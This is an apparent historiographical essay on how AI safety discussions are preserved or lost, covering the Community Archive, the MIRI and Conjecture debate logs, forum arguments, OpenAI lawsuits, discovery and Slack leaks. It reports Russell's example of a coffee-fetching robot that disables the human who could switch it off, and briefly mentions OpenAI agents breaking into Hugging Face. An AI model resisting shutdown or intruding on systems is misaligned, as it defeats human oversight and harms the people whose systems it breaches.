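It is too early to know how well this will work. It may also be of limited use to historians, because the law is meant for research into systemic risks in the European Union. A study of how arguments about dangerous AI spread on X might qualify, but an attempt to find out which researcher first suggested an idea in 2018 would be harder to justify.

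Researchers elsewhere can't rely on the European law. Boutopoulou (September 2026) argued in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* that governments were asking for more evidence about social media while researchers had less data to provide it with. Boutopoulou works for a British taskforce on access to this data and is partly arguing for the taskforce's own proposals, but the loss of free access since 2023 is not in dispute.

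### The Community Archive

Users can also get around the restrictions by sharing copies of their own posts. X lets each user download their own history, and the Community Archive collects these downloads in a searchable public database. Its founder, who goes by Xiq, wanted to preserve important threads and let people trace how ideas spread.

According to *Upload to the Community Archive!*, a user requests a download of their data from X, waits a day or two and then uploads it. The archive takes the user's profile, posts, likes and list of followed accounts. Private messages stay on the user's computer. The archive doesn't store pictures, because of the cost, so a post that consists mainly of a screenshot may make little sense. Each upload contains nothing later than the day of the download. In September 2025 the project released a browser extension that collects posts as people see them,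 which should help keep the archive up to date.

The collection had about a million tweets when *Twitter shut off API access; users are now volunteering their data* described it. By March 2025 it had 11 million likes and 5.5 million tweets from 246 accounts, an average of more than 22,000 tweets each, and it has probably grown since. The accounts come from a mixture of online communities and are not a list of AI safety researchers. There is a link to the field, though, as Community Archive credits Beth Barnes of METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, with funding Xiq.

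The Community Archive gives away 5.5 million tweets that would cost $27,500 to buy from X at half a cent each. It had received only about €6,000 through its public donations page, and it depends heavily on a few enthusiasts. Xiq has reserved the right to close it, though the project promises to try to pass on full copies of the data if he does.

The archive has also published posts that people meant to keep private. For a while Twitter had a Circle feature that let users post to a small group they had chosen. *Uncovering a Privacy Vulnerability in the Community Archive* (alice, 2026) reports that alice found such posts in the public database in February 2025. X's data downloads include them without marking them as restricted, so neither the archive nor the people uploading could easily filter them out.

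Xiq told users in March that the archive was blocking access to the affected dates, but alice found that the repair was incomplete and advised people to delete their uploads until it was finished. Twitter began testing Circle in May 2022 and closed it at the end of October 2023. Blocking that whole period would keep historians from seeing ordinary public posts about the release of ChatGPT and Yudkowsky's article in *TIME*.

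A larger archive would still be biased, because people choose whether to take part. Someone who is proud of their old posts, or likes the idea of open data, is more likely to upload them than someone who regrets a public quarrel or has left the field. Xiq has tried to reduce this bias by personally approaching long-standing and well-connected users. That should bring in more of the important posts, but it also makes the collection depend on who Xiq and the other volunteers think is important.

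Conversations are harder to save this way than individual posts, because each person can upload only their own side. If, hypothetically, a fifth of the people in a discussion volunteered independently of one another, only 4% of two-person exchanges would be complete. The real figure may be higher, since friends tend to persuade each other to join. Opponents have less reason to do so, and the archive may therefore preserve agreement within groups better than arguments between them.

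## Which private or scattered discussions did people publish themselves?

MIRI published, with very little editing, twelve conversations that Eliezer Yudkowsky and other researchers had held on a private Discord server in late 2021. A year later the AI safety company Conjecture held four similar discussions on Slack, but its public collection has only two of the transcripts. Onlookers also copied two long arguments from Facebook and Twitter/X to LessWrong. This material became public because someone wanted people to read it, whereas other documents came out through lawsuits or leaks.

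### The MIRI conversations

In September 2021 MIRI created several Discord channels for arguing about AI risk with people from other organisations. Yudkowsky first debated Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, with Nate Soares as moderator. Paul Christiano, Rohin Shah, Ajeya Cotra, Holden Karnofsky and others joined later. The participants argued mostly about how hard alignment would be and whether AI would transform the world gradually or suddenly.

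Rob Bensinger of MIRI did most of the work of turning the logs into posts. MIRI's *February 2022 Newsletter* (2022) announced the last of these posts and a session in which readers could question the participants. According to the preface to the first log, by Ngo and Yudkowsky, the transcripts are a complete record of the channels. The editors fixed typos and a few confusing sentences, and removed nothing of substance except the names of people who preferred not to be cited. They also moved some messages to make the conversation easier to follow, and marked these changes with extra timestamps.

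The posts include running summaries that Ngo and Soares wrote in Google Docs and, unlike most published drafts, other people's comments on them.

The timestamps let a historian date an opinion to the minute without relying on the writer's later memory of it. At 11:45 on 5 September 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out, Yudkowsky wrote that he suspected "Stack More Layers alone" would not lead to a "GPT-6 which is a true AGI". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI as capable as people at most kinds of thinking.)

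Published logs also preserve people's first reactions. In his discussion with Christiano, Yudkowsky posted a tweet that he considered "an iota of evidence for Paul over Eliezer". He also reported that a program called EfficientZero had allegedly learned Atari games from 100,000 frames, which he thought would refute Christiano's view if true, but he was having trouble finding out how many frames an earlier program had needed. A polished article would probably have left out both the small concession and the unfinished check.

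Even a complete log can omit the most important idea. Yudkowsky thought that whoever built AGI first would have to use it for some drastic act that stopped everyone else from destroying the world with theirs. His example was to build tiny self-replicating machines that would melt all GPUs, the chips used to train AI. But he told Ngo that this was only a stand-in. He said the act he had in mind would be easier to carry out safely, though also politically unacceptable, and he didn't name it.

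The logs are also hard to follow for readers who only want to know where the two sides disagreed. No77e, in *No77e's Shortform*, thought the participants had wasted a chance to use the community's own methods for resolving disagreements, which might have produced a short, precise account. Others have found uses for the full text. An unsigned Google Doc, *Times that Eliezer has mentioned dying with dignity*, collects passages in which Yudkowsky used that phrase, and Barnett (2025), in *2021 MIRI Conversations*, released an audio version with AI-generated voices.

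The text should last reasonably well because MIRI posted it on LessWrong, the Alignment Forum, the EA Forum and its own blog, although the LessWrong and Alignment Forum copies may not be independent.

### Conjecture's discussions

At the end of 2022, Conjecture set out to repeat MIRI's experiment. It invited some independent researchers and people from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic, Open Philanthropy, the FTX Future Fund, MIRI and Christiano's Alignment Research Center (ARC). Each discussion took place in writing in its own private Slack channel and lasted about two hours. The default topic was how hard alignment is.

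Conjecture knew that staff at AI companies expected their managers and communications teams to check anything they said in public. It therefore let participants in the four discussions clarify their positions, remove material that might be dangerous or embarrassing, or veto publication.

| Participant | Affiliation | What happened to the transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | ARC | Published in February 2023 |
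| Rohin Shah | DeepMind | Published in May 2023 |
| John Wentworth | Independent | Announced as coming shortly, but not in the collection |
| Unnamed researcher | OpenAI | Not published, because OpenAI strongly advised against it |

*2022 Conjecture AI Discussions* (Miotti, 2023) contains only a retrospective and the transcripts with Christiano and Shah. It includes no explanation of what happened to the transcript with Wentworth.

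The retrospective also reported that most people Conjecture contacted were very interested, but that many later said their organisations would not let them share their positions publicly. That account was too sweeping. Conjecture explained in the comments that people from Open Philanthropy, the FTX Future Fund and MIRI hadn't been interested at the time, while people from Anthropic had said their company was very strict about public communications and worried about its image.

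Shah also commented, to keep readers from getting the wrong idea about DeepMind. His transcript was late because Conjecture still had to clean it up, and he hadn't yet sent it to anyone at DeepMind for approval. He thought it mostly inaccurate to say that DeepMind had discouraged him from talking about AI risk. So the employers known to have stood in the way were OpenAI and Anthropic. A historian who read the retrospective without its comments would probably have blamed several more employers.

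Conjecture or the researcher may have kept a copy of the OpenAI discussion. If the only copy was in a free Slack workspace, Slack has deleted it by now.

Conjecture paused the project after these four. It had taken a lot of time, and Conjecture thought it lacked the status in the field to persuade more people to take part.

### A debate on Facebook

Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019) that intelligence doesn't by itself produce a drive to dominate. When LeCun shared the article on Facebook, Elliot Olds objected in a comment that power and survival are useful for almost any goal an AI might be given, an idea researchers call instrumental convergence. Olds argued that a capable AI would therefore have a reason to seek power and resist being shut down.

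Stuart Russell, a professor who co-wrote a standard AI textbook, gave a simple mathematical example. In it, a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee, a person might switch it off, and the robot has a button that disables the person. The robot's best strategy is to press the button, even though nobody programmed it to seek power.

LeCun replied that people would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to build a very powerful machine without safeguards in its objective. He later gave Facebook as an example of how quickly people can change a bad objective, since it had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Russell said this proved his own point, because Facebook had given the wrong objective to a system that reached billions of people. LeCun probably would not have offered that example in an article meant to support Russell.

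Ben Pace copied the Facebook exchange to LessWrong and the Alignment Forum "for posterity", as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. Pace fixed typos, improved the formatting and offered to make changes at the request of anyone quoted. The copy names everyone but doesn't give times for individual comments or mark the corrections. These omissions matter little for the main arguments but make it harder to work out who was answering whom, which was sometimes unclear even on Facebook. At one point LeCun couldn't tell whether Russell was replying to him or to Zador. Parlons Futur also reproduced at least part of the exchange, so a historian can compare the wording.

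A later reviewer on LessWrong called the debate clearly historically important but not very enlightening, since nobody seemed to change their mind. It may still be useful to historians, because few other texts show leading AI researchers answering one another directly about this argument in 2019.

### Five days on Twitter/X

The other preserved argument was about LessWrong itself. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, an academic AI safety researcher, wrote on Twitter/X that the site's community seemed designed to keep out people with different intellectual approaches. His main example was how it had received cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), which he had developed with Russell and others. In CIRL, an AI and a person both work towards the person's goals, which only the person knows at first.

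Hadfield-Menell said he had meant CIRL as a precise language for analysing alignment problems, and that people in the community had attacked it as a failed solution. Oliver Habryka answered that LessWrong had more than 100 posts and at least 500 comments about CIRL. He thought the critics were responding to Russell, who had promoted it as a solution.

Hadfield-Menell started a new thread each day for five days. The replies branched so much that people following the argument said they had missed key parts, so a LessWrong user rebuilt the discussion as a single post of about 27,000 words. The user tidied the links and formatting, moved some very short side branches into footnotes, and left out many replies that stated a position without arguing for it. They also left out an earlier day of argument, partly because its main example hadn't held up. These choices make the post far easier to read,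 but readers can't use it to count how many people took each side.

The post is most useful for its accounts of conversations that left no record. Lawrence Chan, a former PhD student in the same research group, remembered Hadfield-Menell explaining the purpose of CIRL several times, starting around 2017. Chan regretted never writing the explanation up, and said that a lot of the group's good thinking from those years "never made it out". Hadfield-Menell had explained it to many LessWrong users in person, but hadn't posted it on the site.

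Shah made the point in a series of posts on LessWrong. Apart from those posts, a historian working from the site would have found a great deal of criticism of CIRL and very little of its inventor's reply. The missing side of the argument became public only because the people involved quarrelled about it openly years later.

Onlookers still make collections like this. In 2026 Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* gathered reactions from around the internet after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Its writer takes sides, so the selection reflects which exchanges one participant in the wider argument found interesting.

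### Logs and summaries

Many private discussions reach the public only as summaries. One LessWrong post summarises a private conversation among several users of the site. A commenter thought it was a good distillation, speaking "as someone who can’t read what it’s a distillation of", and added that a summary is easier to judge when the conversation is available.

The author replied that the post mostly used people's own words, so any distortion would come from the choice of what to include. The author wanted the other participants to say publicly if something important was missing. One conversation had taken place in person over eight hours and left less of a written record, and for that one the author planned to let everyone comment on a draft in Google Docs first. This should catch misquotations, but the participants could also agree to drop a passage that embarrassed all of them, and outsiders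 would never know. The author conceded that there was no complete answer to worries about collusion.

Conjecture published a summary and a transcript together in *Christiano (ARC) and GA (Conjecture) Discuss Alignment Cruxes*, so readers can check one against the other. In the summary, Christiano predicts that 5–50% of total investment will go to alignment. Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture expects 1–5%, and doubts that the money would produce effective research. In the transcript, Christiano's figure is for "what-I’d-call-alignment-investment", and he guesses that Alfour will look at the same spending and say it isn't real alignment work. Alfour agrees that this was what he had been getting at. The summary omits this disagreement about what to count, which explains at least part of the gap between their numbers.

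In the transcript of the discussion between Shah and Connor Leahy, the moderator describes what he takes to be Shah's position, that AI will improve gradually enough for researchers to fix problems as they appear. Shah replies that it is hard to say whether he agrees without a definition of "gradual". The summary omits this exchange, which a historian would want to see before listing Shah as a believer in gradual progress. The transcript also lacks the earlier wording of one of Leahy's messages, which ends with the word "edited" in brackets, presumably Slack's label for a message changed after sending.

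Yudkowsky was so unhappy with early summaries of his debate with Ngo that he put a request at the top of the log asking people to write "Eliezer replied that" instead of "Eliezer's main reply is". This is good advice for historians too, because what he says in a conversation depends on what the other person finds unconvincing. Readers who call one argument his main one are guessing, often wrongly, at what he thinks.

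A summary is safer to rely on when the people it describes can reply in the same place. During the Facebook debate, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio summed up both sides and said where he was guessing at Russell's meaning. Zador agreed with much of the summary. LeCun objected to one comparison, saying that the AI systems he imagined for stopping rogue AIs would be more like police than soldiers. Similarly, the log in *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022) opens with Shah's summary of the Ngo debate and people's comments on it. Shah later published a revised version in a newsletter, so a historian can compare the two.

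Some information, such as a change of mind, is easier to get from a summary because people seldom announce it in the middle of an argument. In *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty*, the other participant lists where the two agreed and differed, and reports having changed some views as a result of the discussion.

### Who agrees to publish?

These discussions are a poor sample of private ones. The people in Conjecture's project knew strangers might read what they wrote, and Christiano and Alfour exchanged lists of topics by email beforehand. Employees also needed a company willing to let them speak. Hadfield-Menell said he had been through many similar arguments and chose to have this one in public so that more people would know what they were like.

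Whether private discussions get published also depends on the publisher's aims. One LessWrong commenter guessed that MIRI released its logs because it had come to care more about making its pessimism credible in public than about the risk of hinting at dangerous ideas. If so, MIRI might have kept the same conversations private in 2018.

Company staff can sometimes publish a conclusion without the argument behind it. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* adapts a document its author wrote for colleagues at Anthropic about a month earlier. The author thanks 19 people for discussions and comments, but readers can't see what they said or what the author changed for the public version.

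Some awkward material still gets published. Yudkowsky noticed that he came across as evasive in the first MIRI log, and the log went out anyway with a note from him explaining why. Bensinger once quoted a private follow-up conversation in an EA Forum comment, including Buck's remark that Bensinger's account of someone's views had seemed like "a ridiculous straw man". People who already argue in public may mind publishing such material less than others.

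These exchanges vary more in tone than in subject. All are debates about ideas or about how a community treats them, and none records a group deciding whom to hire, which project to drop or whether a model was safe to release.

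## What have lawsuits and leaks revealed, and what do they leave out?

Groups rarely publish the messages in which they decide who will be in charge, but lawsuits have made some of OpenAI's public, including the founders' emails and texts and one founder's private journal. These documents reveal a lot about why the founders started the organisation and how they fought over control of it. They contain much less about how to make AI safe, because the lawyers who chose them were arguing about money, promises and competition.

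### How a private message becomes a public exhibit

Discovery is the stage of a lawsuit when each side must hand over relevant documents. In the United States, it depends on a duty to preserve evidence. As OpenAI (2026) explained in a brief against xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, that duty begins once a party knows, or should know, that evidence may matter in a future lawsuit. Employees whose messages delete automatically after a week must then turn that setting off.

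If one side in a lawsuit fails to keep messages it should have preserved, a judge can order measures to repair the harm. If the judge finds that it meant to keep evidence from the other side, the judge can tell the jury to assume that the lost messages were unfavourable to it, or even end the case in the opponent's favour.

In a lawsuit, lawyers search only the files of selected people at a company, who are called custodians. The side handing over the documents generally chooses them, and the other side has to give the judge a reason to add anyone else. In a competition case against Apple and OpenAI, xAI and X Corp. asked for the files of Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, and its head of software engineering, Craig Federighi. In an *Order* of May 2026, the US District Court for the Northern District of Texas added Federighi, who had probably been a key decision-maker when Apple built ChatGPT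 into the iPhone. It refused to add Cook because nobody had explained what his files would contain that Federighi's wouldn't.

The documents must also be relevant to the claims and worth the trouble of producing. xAI asked for all documents about Apple's rules for employees' use of AI, arguing that Apple had publicly praised the safety of OpenAI's products while limiting their use inside the company. The judge told Apple to hand over the rules but not the documents discussing them, so xAI's lawyers would not learn what anyone at Apple had said for or against the rules.

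Lawsuits can expose messages from employees' personal accounts. In the *New York Times*' copyright case, a magistrate judge ordered the production of some direct messages that OpenAI and Microsoft employees had sent on X, SDNY Blog reported. OpenAI had argued that it didn't control those messages, because California law bars employers from requesting access to employees' accounts.

Lawsuits don't normally reveal confidential legal advice. Whitford (2026) reports in *OpenAI privilege order precludes difficult defense calculus for AI companies* that a court ruled OpenAI did not have to hand over internal conversations about why it had deleted pirated books collected for training.

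A document handed over in a lawsuit goes to the other side's lawyers, often under an order that limits who may read it, and doesn't become public just by being handed over. xAI marked some of its written answers "outside counsel's eyes only", so OpenAI's own staff could not see them. OpenAI described the answers in its public brief instead of attaching them.

The public usually sees a document exchanged in a lawsuit only when a lawyer attaches it to an open court filing or shows it at a trial. *Musk v. Altman*, in which Musk accuses OpenAI of abandoning its charitable mission, gives some idea of how few documents become public. The case went before a jury on 27 April 2026. Field's *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman* describes the exhibits in the order they came out, and the first 25 have numbers ranging from 5 to 773. Lawyers sometimes skip numbers, but the gaps suggest that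 they had hundreds more exhibits ready, and those would have been only a selection from what the two sides had exchanged.

A settlement can end the process earlier. In September 2026, X Corp. and xAI, by then called SpaceXAI, settled their claims against Apple (Katz, 2026, *Elon Musk's X, SpaceXAI Resolve Apple Antitrust Claims*). The terms are confidential, and the court would not let even OpenAI see them (Law360, *OpenAI Can't See SpaceXAI, Apple Antitrust Settlement Terms*). The claims against OpenAI continued, so some of Apple's documents could still become public at a trial. If those claims settle too, Federighi's files will probably stay with the lawyers.

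### The OpenAI founders' emails

Musk co-founded OpenAI in 2015, gave it money and left its board in 2018. OpenAI published a few of the founders' emails in March 2024 to answer Musk's first lawsuit. Musk's lawyers filed a larger set that November, and OpenAI replied in December with its own selection. More came out as exhibits at the 2026 trial.

Before these documents were released, the founders' public statements were the main source on their aims. In December 2015, OpenAI announced itself as a nonprofit that could concentrate on benefiting humanity because it had no financial obligations. In an email about the draft announcement, Musk wrote that the "whole point of this release is to attract top talent". The announcement may still have been sincere, but its recruiting purpose is a good reason not to treat it as a full account of what the founders believed.

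In private they talked more about Google. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, later OpenAI's chief executive, told Musk he thought humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google developed it first. A month later he proposed a laboratory in which safety would be "a first-class requirement". Five people, including himself, Musk and Bill Gates, would decide how to use the technology when the right use wasn't obvious. Musk replied, "Agree on all."

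Some early safety plans were quite specific. In October 2015 Altman suggested a Safety Board, starting with the two of them, which would act as a "second key" for releasing anything dangerous. In November he planned to write into the bylaws that the board must approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity, and to mention this in researchers' contracts. The public announcement included none of this. Historians of AI safety can now ask what happened to these plans, which they would hardly have thought to do from the announcement alone.

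The emails also complicate Musk's complaint that OpenAI betrayed its nonprofit mission. By the summer of 2017 the founders had concluded that they would need billions of dollars for computers, and Musk was negotiating over a for-profit company. He registered one that September, according to OpenAI (2024). A table of proposed shares listed him at 51.2% and Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever at about 11% each.

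Brockman and Sutskever objected, writing to Musk that the structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". In the same email they told Altman that they didn't understand why the CEO title mattered so much to him, and that they hadn't been able to fully trust his judgement. Musk ended the negotiations and told them to either leave or carry on as a nonprofit. The email shows that Sutskever had some doubts about Altman six years before he took part in firing him in 2023.

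Another message from that month connects the quarrel to the wider AI safety community. Shivon Zilis, who worked for Musk, told him Altman had said that Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, was "irked by the move to for-profit" and might have offered more money if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit. This is third-hand, so it would be unwise to rely on it without Karnofsky's own account.

Each side published what helped it. In its timeline for November 2015, OpenAI says Musk questioned the nonprofit structure, citing an email in which he preferred an ordinary company alongside a nonprofit. But in another email from the same month, which became a trial exhibit, Musk suggested an "independent, pure play 501c3" (a charity). A reader who saw only one of these emails could easily think he had settled on a structure, when the two together show he hadn't.

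#### Early arguments about openness

The most important exchange for the history of private discussion may be one from January 2016, which OpenAI released in March 2024. Someone had sent Musk a blog post in which Scott Alexander argued that giving everyone access to powerful AI could be dangerous. Sutskever answered that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "open" in its name meant that everyone should share the benefits, but that it was fine not to share the science, and Musk replied "Yup."

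OpenAI said publicly in its 2018 charter that it expected to publish less. The email shows that its leaders had accepted the idea more than two years earlier, within a month of launching the organisation.

By January 2018, the emails also contained a commercial argument. Andrej Karpathy, whom Musk had hired from OpenAI to work at Tesla, wrote that OpenAI couldn't seriously compete with Google on its existing funding, and that if it kept doing research in the open, it might be helping Google "for free". The emails show people close to OpenAI giving a safety reason and a commercial reason at different times, but they don't show how much either one influenced later decisions.

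#### Technical details and imperfect copies

Technical information sometimes comes out because it supports a legal point. To show how much money it had needed, OpenAI published a long email by Sutskever from July 2017. In it, Sutskever wrote that OpenAI had 55 staff and 600 GPUs, and predicted that it would "completely solve the problem of adversarial examples", inputs designed to fool an AI system, by the end of August. Researchers were still working on that problem years later. The email is useful evidence of what a leading researcher expected in 2017, but several lines near the end are blacked out, and readers can't tell what they were about.

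The 2024 court files were awkward to read, so a LessWrong user had an AI system transcribe them and arranged the messages by date. The user checked every email against the original. The AI had corrected one of Altman's typos and left out one email from a tangled thread, but otherwise copied the text accurately. The hardest thing to reproduce was who was copied on each message.

Readers found a bigger problem in the official versions, which disagree on the wording of a September 2017 email from Sutskever to Musk and Altman. In the court's copy, Sutskever describes considering a final commitment "given the non-solicit agreement". OpenAI's copy has "even the non-solicit agreement". The first wording makes the agreement a reason for committing, or at least part of the background, while the second makes it one of the things they were committing to. Presumably one version contains a copying error.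 OpenAI's release also includes messages from 2015 that are missing from the court's set, so a historian needs both.

Later text messages between Musk and Altman differ in tone from their public quarrel. In February 2023 Altman told Musk "You're my hero" and said Musk's public attacks on OpenAI hurt, according to Fortune (2026). By then Altman had a strong reason to flatter a powerful critic, so the texts are better evidence of how the two men dealt with each other than of what Altman thought.

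### Brockman's journal and Sutskever's memo

Musk's suit brought to light a private journal kept by Brockman, OpenAI's president. Unlike an email, a journal may have no intended reader. In an entry from late 2017, Brockman wrote that telling Musk they were committed to the nonprofit would be a lie if they turned it into a company three months later. OpenAI accused Musk's lawyers of quoting the journal selectively. That may be fair, since people often use a diary to try out thoughts they later reject, and one entry doesn't settle what Brockman finally intended.

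Once lawyers in one case have revealed a document, lawyers in others know to ask for it, so anyone in the industry who keeps a diary now has a reason to stop. In March 2026 a judge in the copyright cases ordered OpenAI to hand over the journal there too, as ChatGPT Is Eating the World reported in *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes* (2026).

Musk's suit also produced the fullest account so far of how OpenAI's board came to fire Altman in November 2023. In his post on Twitter/X at the time, Sutskever said only that he regretted his part in it. In October 2025 he had to answer questions under oath, and he testified that he had written a 52-page memo about Altman at the request of the independent directors. The memo included screenshots of Slack messages, most or all of which had come from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer.

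Sutskever sent the memo as a self-deleting email because he was afraid it would leak. At least one copy survived, and Musk's lawyers questioned him about the text two years later.

The screenshots show how messages from a company's private Slack can survive in a second document. But the people who chose them were making a case against Altman, and readers would need the surrounding conversations to judge the screenshots fairly. Sutskever acknowledged that he had accepted some of Murati's claims without checking them with the people involved, and said he had since learned how important first-hand knowledge was.

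Sutskever had written a second memo, about Brockman, which took longer to obtain. *OpenAI Co-Founder Dodges Musk Contempt Bid, For Now* (Koenig, 2025) reports that on 29 October 2025 a magistrate judge refused to let Musk start contempt proceedings against an OpenAI co-founder who had limited his answers in a second round of questioning and put conditions on a key document. Two days later, MLex (2025) reported that the district judge had upheld an order for Sutskever to hand over the Brockman memo. The judge noted that the board had reviewed the memo before firing Altman.

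### Self-deleting messages at xAI

Discovery can only produce messages that still exist. On 2 February 2026, OpenAI accused xAI of systematically destroying evidence in the competition case by using self-deleting messages for business on Signal and XChat, X's encrypted messaging service.

OpenAI's main evidence was a sworn statement by xAI's former chief financial officer, who had worked there from April to July 2025. He said that senior leaders discussed business almost exclusively on Signal, and that Musk set their messages to disappear within a week, or sooner if the information was more sensitive. He said he had seen less email at xAI than at any other company in his 25-year career. He also couldn't remember anyone telling him to preserve documents, although xAI and Musk were already suing OpenAI in another case.

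The witness now works for OpenAI, which is a reason for caution, and he spent less than four months at xAI. But he was describing conversations he had taken part in, and the accusation had some precedent. In 2022, when Twitter sued Musk for trying to back out of buying it, a Delaware court concluded that people on Musk's side had probably let relevant Signal messages be deleted automatically and that those messages could not be recovered.

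xAI's answer is known mainly from its opponent's description. OpenAI had asked xAI and X Corp. to admit that their executives and employees had used self-deleting tools to discuss matters relevant to the case. They first objected that the question was irrelevant. They then denied it on the ground that they weren't currently aware of any such messages. OpenAI replied, reasonably enough, that nobody would be aware of messages that had already disappeared.

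In April, X Corp. also accused OpenAI of having "persistently evaded" discovery (Varona, 2026, *OpenAI 'Persistently Evaded' Antitrust Suit Discovery, X Says*).

The court had not ruled on the deletion motion when 9to5Mac described it in *xAI accused of destroying evidence in antitrust case against Apple and OpenAI* that February. The dispute then turned to messages that might still exist, and on 13 May the magistrate judge ordered X Corp. and xAI to hand over relevant emails from Musk's Tesla and SpaceX accounts, and to finish producing his texts and XChat messages, by 3 June. A California judge had already made a similar ruling about his business emails in *Musk v. Altman*, according to Law360's *Musk’s Business Emails Subject To Email Discovery In AI Suit* (2025).

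X Corp. and xAI objected to the May order. By the end of that month they had produced 10 emails written by Musk, two of his text exchanges and no Signal or XChat messages, according to an OpenAI filing described in MLex's *OpenAI says US judge should reject X's objection to producing Musk messages* (2026). X Corp. replied that nobody was refusing to cooperate, that Musk was not a plaintiff, and that OpenAI should ask Tesla and SpaceX for their own emails (MLex, *X Corp. defends objection to producing Musk messages in US antitrust suit*, 2026). The district judge sided with OpenAI in early June, finding reason to believe that Musk had done X Corp. or xAI business through his Tesla and SpaceX email accounts (Mealey's, *Federal Judge Says X Corp. Must Turn Over Tesla, SpaceX Emails*, 2026).

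That ruling can make old emails available, but it can't recover a Signal message that disappeared in 2025. If the former finance chief is right, historians will find the fewest documents about whatever xAI's leaders considered most sensitive. They may also overestimate how much the company did by email, because the emails survived.

### Two leaks from Slack

An employee who thinks outsiders should see a message can leak it to a journalist the same day, even if it isn't relevant to any lawsuit.

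In June 2025 *WIRED* published a Slack memo in which Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told colleagues that Meta's hiring of several OpenAI researchers felt as if someone had broken into their home and stolen something. The next month *WIRED* obtained a Slack message from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explaining to staff why the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. Amodei admitted that the decision would probably enrich dictators and said he was unhappy about that, but he thought staying at the frontier of AI would be much harder without the money.

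Amodei's message bears more directly on AI safety than most of the court exhibits do. Anthropic has long argued that a company worried about AI's dangers can do more good if it is among the leaders, and in the message its chief executive weighed that goal against the influence of authoritarian governments. A public statement about the investment would probably have been less blunt.

Both messages went from a senior person to many employees. Such messages are the easiest to leak, because any of hundreds of people could have leaked them and the company may never find out who did. If two researchers argue privately about a safety test, either can leak the exchange, but the other will immediately know who did it. Leaks therefore tend to preserve much more of what leaders told their staff than of what colleagues said to one another.

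### Whose files do lawyers ask for?

Lawyers may not need the files that an AI safety historian would most like to read. In January 2026 xAI asked the US District Court for the Northern District of Texas to add the files of Jan Leike, OpenAI's former safety leader, to the search. The court's *Order* of 22 January 2026 gave OpenAI a week to respond. OpenAI called the request a fishing expedition.

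The court refused the request for Leike's documents. According to the ruling quoted by 9to5Mac, they appeared to have little or no relevance, because Leike hadn't worked on the Apple project and had left OpenAI too early. He resigned a month before Apple and OpenAI announced their deal in June 2024. The decision was sensible for a case about whether Apple had unfairly shut out a rival chatbot, but it left undisclosed any records OpenAI still has of Leike's internal arguments about safety.

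Courts may refuse to order a search of a person's files even when the files have some relevance, because each extra search takes time and money. In a copyright case that authors brought against OpenAI, the US District Court for the Northern District of California (2025) declined to add another person whose files would be searched, because the plaintiffs already had an unusually large number and had shown nothing new to justify one more.

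The trial exhibits have the same slant. Of the first 25 on Field's list, 17 deal at least partly with money, ownership, legal structure or control. Several mention the danger of powerful AI, usually in arguments about who should control it. None, as Field describes them, discusses how to design or train a system to behave safely. These were early exhibits, and most date from 2015 to 2018, when OpenAI was small. But a debate about training methods from any year would have done little to help a lawyer prove that Altman broke a promise to Musk.

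This selection covers only part of the founders' conversation. After reading the 2024 emails, one LessWrong commenter concluded that the people at the top never seriously discussed what they were trying to achieve, partly because the emails didn't mention such a discussion. Another replied that Musk and Altman had both read *Superintelligence* and had each met Bostrom in 2015, and that Altman had written thoughtful public blog posts about AI that year. Musk's lawyers had no need to file those posts, and any record of a conversation with Bostrom would not have helped them show who had promised what.

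## How much of the history is out of reach, and how can the gap mislead?

Nobody has measured how much of the AI safety discussion is out of reach. A count would require access to every company's servers and every researcher's inbox, and would still miss anything already deleted. Historians can make rough estimates for a single document or channel. They can also anticipate the errors that come from working only with public posts, such as dating ideas too late, crediting the wrong people and mistaking opinions on a few forums for the views of the whole field.

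### What can be estimated

Suppose a published post has 10 comments and its draft had 100, roughly the ratio Wei Dai reported in 2019. Someone reading the post sees 10 of the 110 comments, or 9%. If half of the draft comments were only corrections, the reader sees 10 of the 60 substantive ones, or 17%.

Neither figure applies to the whole field, because many posts probably never had a draft that anyone else read. If every post drew 10 public comments but only one in five had a draft with 100 private comments, readers would see a third of all the comments. Readers also can't tell from a post's 10 public comments whether its draft had 100 more.

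Firmer estimates are possible for some channels. Under Slack's current rules, members of a free workspace with constant activity since 2019 can see about 3% of its messages, and Pew found that 18% of tweets disappeared from view within about three months. But combining such rates into a total would require knowing how much people wrote in each channel, which nobody knows.

A method that ecologists use to count fish could give a rough minimum for the number of unpublished drafts. Suppose a historian finds 40 drafts mentioned in public posts. Interviews then turn up 30 drafts, of which 12, or 40%, were already on the first list. If posts mention 40% of all drafts, there were about 100 drafts, and 42 of them are on neither list. The true number would probably be higher, because people tend to mention the same well-known drafts in both places.

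### Which losses are permanent?

Some material is permanently lost, including old messages from free Slack workspaces, Signal messages whose timers ran out, and tweets that people deleted before anyone copied them.

A record can survive after it has been deleted, so historians may be too quick to treat it as lost. *Scarcity or Abundance?* (Rosenzweig, 2003) describes Bert Is Evil, a joke website that put a Sesame Street puppet into pictures with villains. In October 2001, after a picture of the puppet with Osama bin Laden had turned up on anti-American posters, the creator deleted the site and asked fans to stop spreading their copies. Several copies stayed up anyway, and the Internet Archive had versions going back to March 1997. Sutskever's self-deleting memo about Altman also survived in at least one copy.

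Stories of loss can also be exaggerated. By 1979 the Census Bureau had copied nearly all the data tapes from the 1960 US census, and deterioration had ruined only 1,575 records. Yet according to Rosenzweig, the story that computers could no longer read the tapes is widely repeated.

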